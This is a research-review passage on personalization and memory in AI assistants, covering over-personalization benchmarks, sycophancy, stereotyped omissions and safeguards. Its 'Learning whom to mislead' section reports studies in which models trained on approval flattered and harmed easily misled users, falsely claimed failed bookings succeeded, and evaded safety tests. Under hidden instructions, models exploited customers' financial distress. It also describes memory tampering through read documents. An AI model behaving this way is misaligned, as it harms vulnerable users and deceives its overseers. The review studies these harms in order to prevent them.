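A memory can also be accurate and still not belong in a reply. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and divides it into three kinds. *Irrelevance* is bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for. *Repetition* is giving nearly the same reply to different questions because the replies draw on the same memory. *Sycophancy* includes agreeing with false statements or false memories, and always taking the user's side in a moral dispute.

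The researchers wrote 1,700 test questions from the long conversation histories of 20 people, and tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. The simplest system, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up relevant passages from past conversations. The other three also condense those conversations into summaries, profiles or linked events. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the models, where higher scores mean less over-personalization.

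| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| RAG | 56.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| MEMOS | 41.9 | 33.9 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Adding memory lowered every model's score, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model without memories can't bring up an irrelevant one and so gets nearly full marks for avoiding irrelevance. The scores for resisting false statements are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on these without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

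A memory system that never mentioned anything personal would do well on this test but be useless. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the systems could recall facts when a question required them. With GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS had the best recall, answering 78% of these questions correctly compared with 49% for RAG, but it was also among the worst for overuse. Mem0 answered only 6% correctly and still overused what it had stored, so overuse isn't simply a result of good recall.

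Part of the explanation is that the memory systems nearly always retrieved something, even for questions unrelated to the user's history. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Retrieving only memories that closely match the question would not solve this, because some test questions resembled a user's interests without being about the user. For these, the systems retrieved close matches that the models should have ignored.

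Pulipaka and colleagues report even higher failure rates for 18 models. The median model wrongly carried memories from one part of life into another in 53% of test cases, and gave answers biased by stored beliefs in 97%. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The test is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories. How well a model avoided failures was only weakly related to how well it used relevant memories.

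### Side effects on ordinary questions

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called PRISK to separate the effects of a profile from those of retrieved conversations. They gave 13 models the same questions with neither, with one, and with both. The models' average scores out of 100 were as follows.

| What the score measures | No user information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
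|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Mentioning options useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Not drifting towards the user's preferences | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile caused most of the decline. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the third score fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when the researchers added a profile. In a further test, they reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides.

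Profiles had a much smaller effect on accuracy, lowering it by at most 4.3% on general-knowledge, common-sense and arithmetic questions. Using a profile is therefore less risky when someone asks for help with a sum than when they ask which of two options is better.

The most surprising result is in the second row of the table. A generic reply mentioned 81% of the options that would help a user, but a personalized one mentioned only 40%, although tailored advice should cover more of them. To measure this, the researchers pooled the options that models suggested to 50 invented users, about 20 for each question, and marked which ones would help each user. The measure favours long lists, because a reply loses nothing by including useless options. A good adviser who mentioned only three suitable options could score poorly.

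Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate how useful the replies were and found that large changes in behaviour did not bring proportional changes in usefulness. They conclude that the right amount of personalization depends on the task. For example, adapting to a user's mood may be welcome in a conversation about grief but distracting in one about tax law.

### Private traits and stereotypes

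An assistant can infer traits that a user never states. Many of the students in the study by Jain and colleagues used the chatbot for coursework, writing and practical advice, and two models then guessed the students' politics and personality. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models did better on personality, but those ratings may be too high because people tend to accept flattering, general descriptions of themselves. This is less of a concern for political labels, which are harder to keep vague.

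Even a model of habits can be revealing, since a record of how someone types, pauses and corrects errors could suggest dyslexia, a tremor or an unfamiliar language. The usual defence, that the assistant needs this information to help and that the user benefits, is reasonable for the task at hand. It is less reasonable when the assistant brings up the inference later in an unrelated conversation, or shows it on a screen that a colleague can see.

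When an assistant knows little about a user, it may guess what they want from the groups they belong to. This can improve average accuracy and still be unfair. Suppose half of an assistant's users are over 60, and 60% of them want simplified instructions, compared with 20% of younger users. If the assistant ignores age, its best policy is to give everyone full instructions, which is wrong for 40% of users. If it uses age, it will give simplified instructions to everyone over 60 and full instructions to everyone else, which is wrong for only 30% of users. But older users who want full instructions used to get them, and now the assistant talks down to them because of their age.

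Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the options that personalized replies left out. For each option and each attribute, they calculated

exclusion gap = share of users with the attribute denied a useful option − the same share among other users

Gaps appeared by gender, age and physical health, often along stereotyped lines. Each of the 50 invented users had many attributes, so a gap that seems to come from age may partly reflect another attribute correlated with age in that sample. The best answer to the worry about stereotyping is to treat group membership only as a starting point, which evidence from the individual soon outweighs. That works for users who stay long enough and who are free to show what they want in response to the replies they get.

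### Learning whom to mislead

An assistant trained on approval can learn to treat some users worse than others. Suppose 2% of users are easily misled. They approve of 90% of harmful but flattering replies and 50% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of the harmful replies and 80% of the honest ones. The table shows average approval for three policies.

| Policy | Average approval |
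|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 11.6% |
| Be honest with everyone | 79.4% |
| Flatter only the easily misled | 80.2% |

Training will favour honesty by a wide margin if the assistant can't tell users apart, but will favour flattering only some users if it can. In the latter case, a designer who looks at average approval will see only a small improvement.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. It distinguished the two groups by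 cues in the users' descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce manipulative behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. In a booking task, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training that made the model manipulative.

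All the users were simulated, and the differences between them were probably clearer than those between real people. But the argument depends only on the model being rewarded for approval and having some information about who is giving it. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. Personalization removes that protection. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that personalized systems could tailor manipulation to individuals and gradually change what those people want.

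More recent models can exploit a weakness without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no hidden instruction, but with the instruction it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

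To measure such targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. The instruction made nine open-weight models use what the customer had said as leverage more often with both groups. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those without money worries, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Of the 15 models, 12 targeted money trouble or distress. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the instruction, and GPT-5.4-mini often followed it but exploited customers short of money less than those without money worries, so developers can evidently prevent some of this behaviour.

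*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to manipulation depended on how a message invoked authority, urgency or other people's choices. Someone who resists one approach may give in to another, so protecting a list of vulnerable users would be only a partial solution.

### Theft and tampering

A stored profile keeps personal details in one place, so a thief does not have to piece them together from many conversations. It can also be tampered with if the assistant reads web pages, emails or shared documents and then writes its own notes. A sentence from a stranger's document could be saved as a fact about the user, and would then influence every conversation in which the software supplies that note. Storing less reduces both risks. Recording the source of each entry and accepting personal facts only from the user's own messages make tampering harder.

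### Two ways to misread a user

These drawbacks are justified only if personalization reduces misreadings, and at first it may not. Take 1,000 satisfied users, of whom 50 are retypers who delete 70% of suggestions and the rest delete 10%. A population-level model misreads the 50 as dissatisfied. Suppose a personal model uses each user's responses to ten suggestions that the designer knows they liked, and classifies anyone who deletes three or more as a habitual deleter. It will recognize nearly all the retypers. It will also mislabel about 67 ordinary users who happened to delete three or more, and will then discount their deletions when they are dissatisfied.

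More data corrects the personal model's errors but not the population-level model's. With 100 known suggestions and a cut-off of 30 deletions, the personal model would mislabel almost nobody, while the population-level model would still misread the same 50 people.

That advantage disappears if the personal model affects the evidence it learns from. Suppose a user would accept 80% of long sentences and 60% of short ones, and a writing assistant tries one of each. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the user rejects the long one and accepts the short one. If the assistant then always offers the style with the better record, it will never offer another long sentence, because the acceptance rate for long sentences will stay at 0% and the rate for short ones will always be higher. The user will appear satisfied in the log, accepting 60% of suggestions, even though they would have accepted 80%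 of long sentences.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on personalized robots, describes similar feedback loops and self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a system steers people towards the behaviour it predicts. The narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured makes such loops more likely, since a user can't choose an option that never appears. A shared model can create loops too, but other users' choices still provide evidence about the alternatives. With a personal model, that evidence has to come from the user, through direct questions or occasional suggestions that don't match the model's predictions.

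### Adapting the interpretation or the answer

Personalization can mean several things, and they don't carry the same risks. Ryan and colleagues distinguish between adapting what an assistant says and adapting how it says it. An assistant can also adapt how it interprets the user. The human model then becomes

P(action | situation, goal, user)

while the choice of reply depends only on the inferred goal and the situation. For the retyper, a deletion counts for less, but the answer to a question about contract law stays the same.

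A separate program could store the user's deletion rate and pass the language model only the conclusion that the user is probably satisfied. The model would then have no opinions or biography to mirror, which in principle avoids much of the sycophancy. None of the studies of sycophancy and memory above tested this design, so the case for it is inferred from how the harms arise.

The separation is also incomplete. The program still needs a long record of the user's behaviour, which someone could steal or use to infer private traits. Its conclusions affect what the assistant offers next, so it can still reinforce a mistake. Some inferred goals also bring the harm back. For example, if the program concludes that a user wants reassurance, the assistant may agree with everything they say.

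Better interpretation could reduce manipulation. The easily misled users in the example above approve of 90% of harmful replies and 50% of honest ones. A thumbs-up from one of them is therefore 1.8 times as likely after a harmful reply as after an honest one, so under a correct model of these users it is evidence that the reply was harmful. An assistant rewarded for the benefit it infers, rather than for the thumbs-up, would gain nothing by flattering them. But an assistant rewarded for thumbs-ups could use the same approval rates to choose whom to target. Learning the rates also requires some replies that the designer already knows to be honest or harmful.

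### Visible profiles, limits and expiry

Users are bad at noticing when an assistant has become too agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which endorsed their misconceptions. The novices did significantly worse with that chatbot and corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference, so a safeguard that relied on user complaints would have missed most of the problem.

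Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their memory profile, marking which details influenced each reply, and letting people turn personalization down. They did not test these ideas. A written persona, like those Ryan and colleagues produce, is easy to display and correct, whereas a user can't check a set of numbers inside a neural network. But written profiles of this kind also increased sycophancy in several models, so a designer might show the profile to the user and withhold it from the model that writes the replies.

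Attempts to limit how assistants use memory have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues told models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had both a user profile and retrieved conversations, this instruction raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for not drifting towards the user's preferences rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, still below the 55.1 it scored with no user information. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing memories after retrieval, which had limited benefit and often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories.

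Later benchmarks are designed to measure both sides of this trade-off. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant ignores, restricts, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing filters that control what an assistant writes to memory, while tracking how much useful personalization remains.

Better-trained models are another safeguard, but success on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini did not exploit customers' money troubles in the study by Jiang and colleagues, but in the PRISK tests its score for not drifting towards the user's preferences fell from 99.5 to 20.3 when it had both a user profile and past conversations. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when users appeared to like the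 new model.

Expiry, in which an assistant discards old inferences, is the least tested safeguard, and none of these studies measures its effects. It would limit the damage from a wrong or stolen profile, but after each expiry the assistant would have to relearn habits that had not changed, and would again misread the user who retypes. A designer could set different time limits for different inferences. For example, the inference that a user disliked last week's suggestions could expire within days, while an estimate of how often they retype could last until their behaviour contradicts it.
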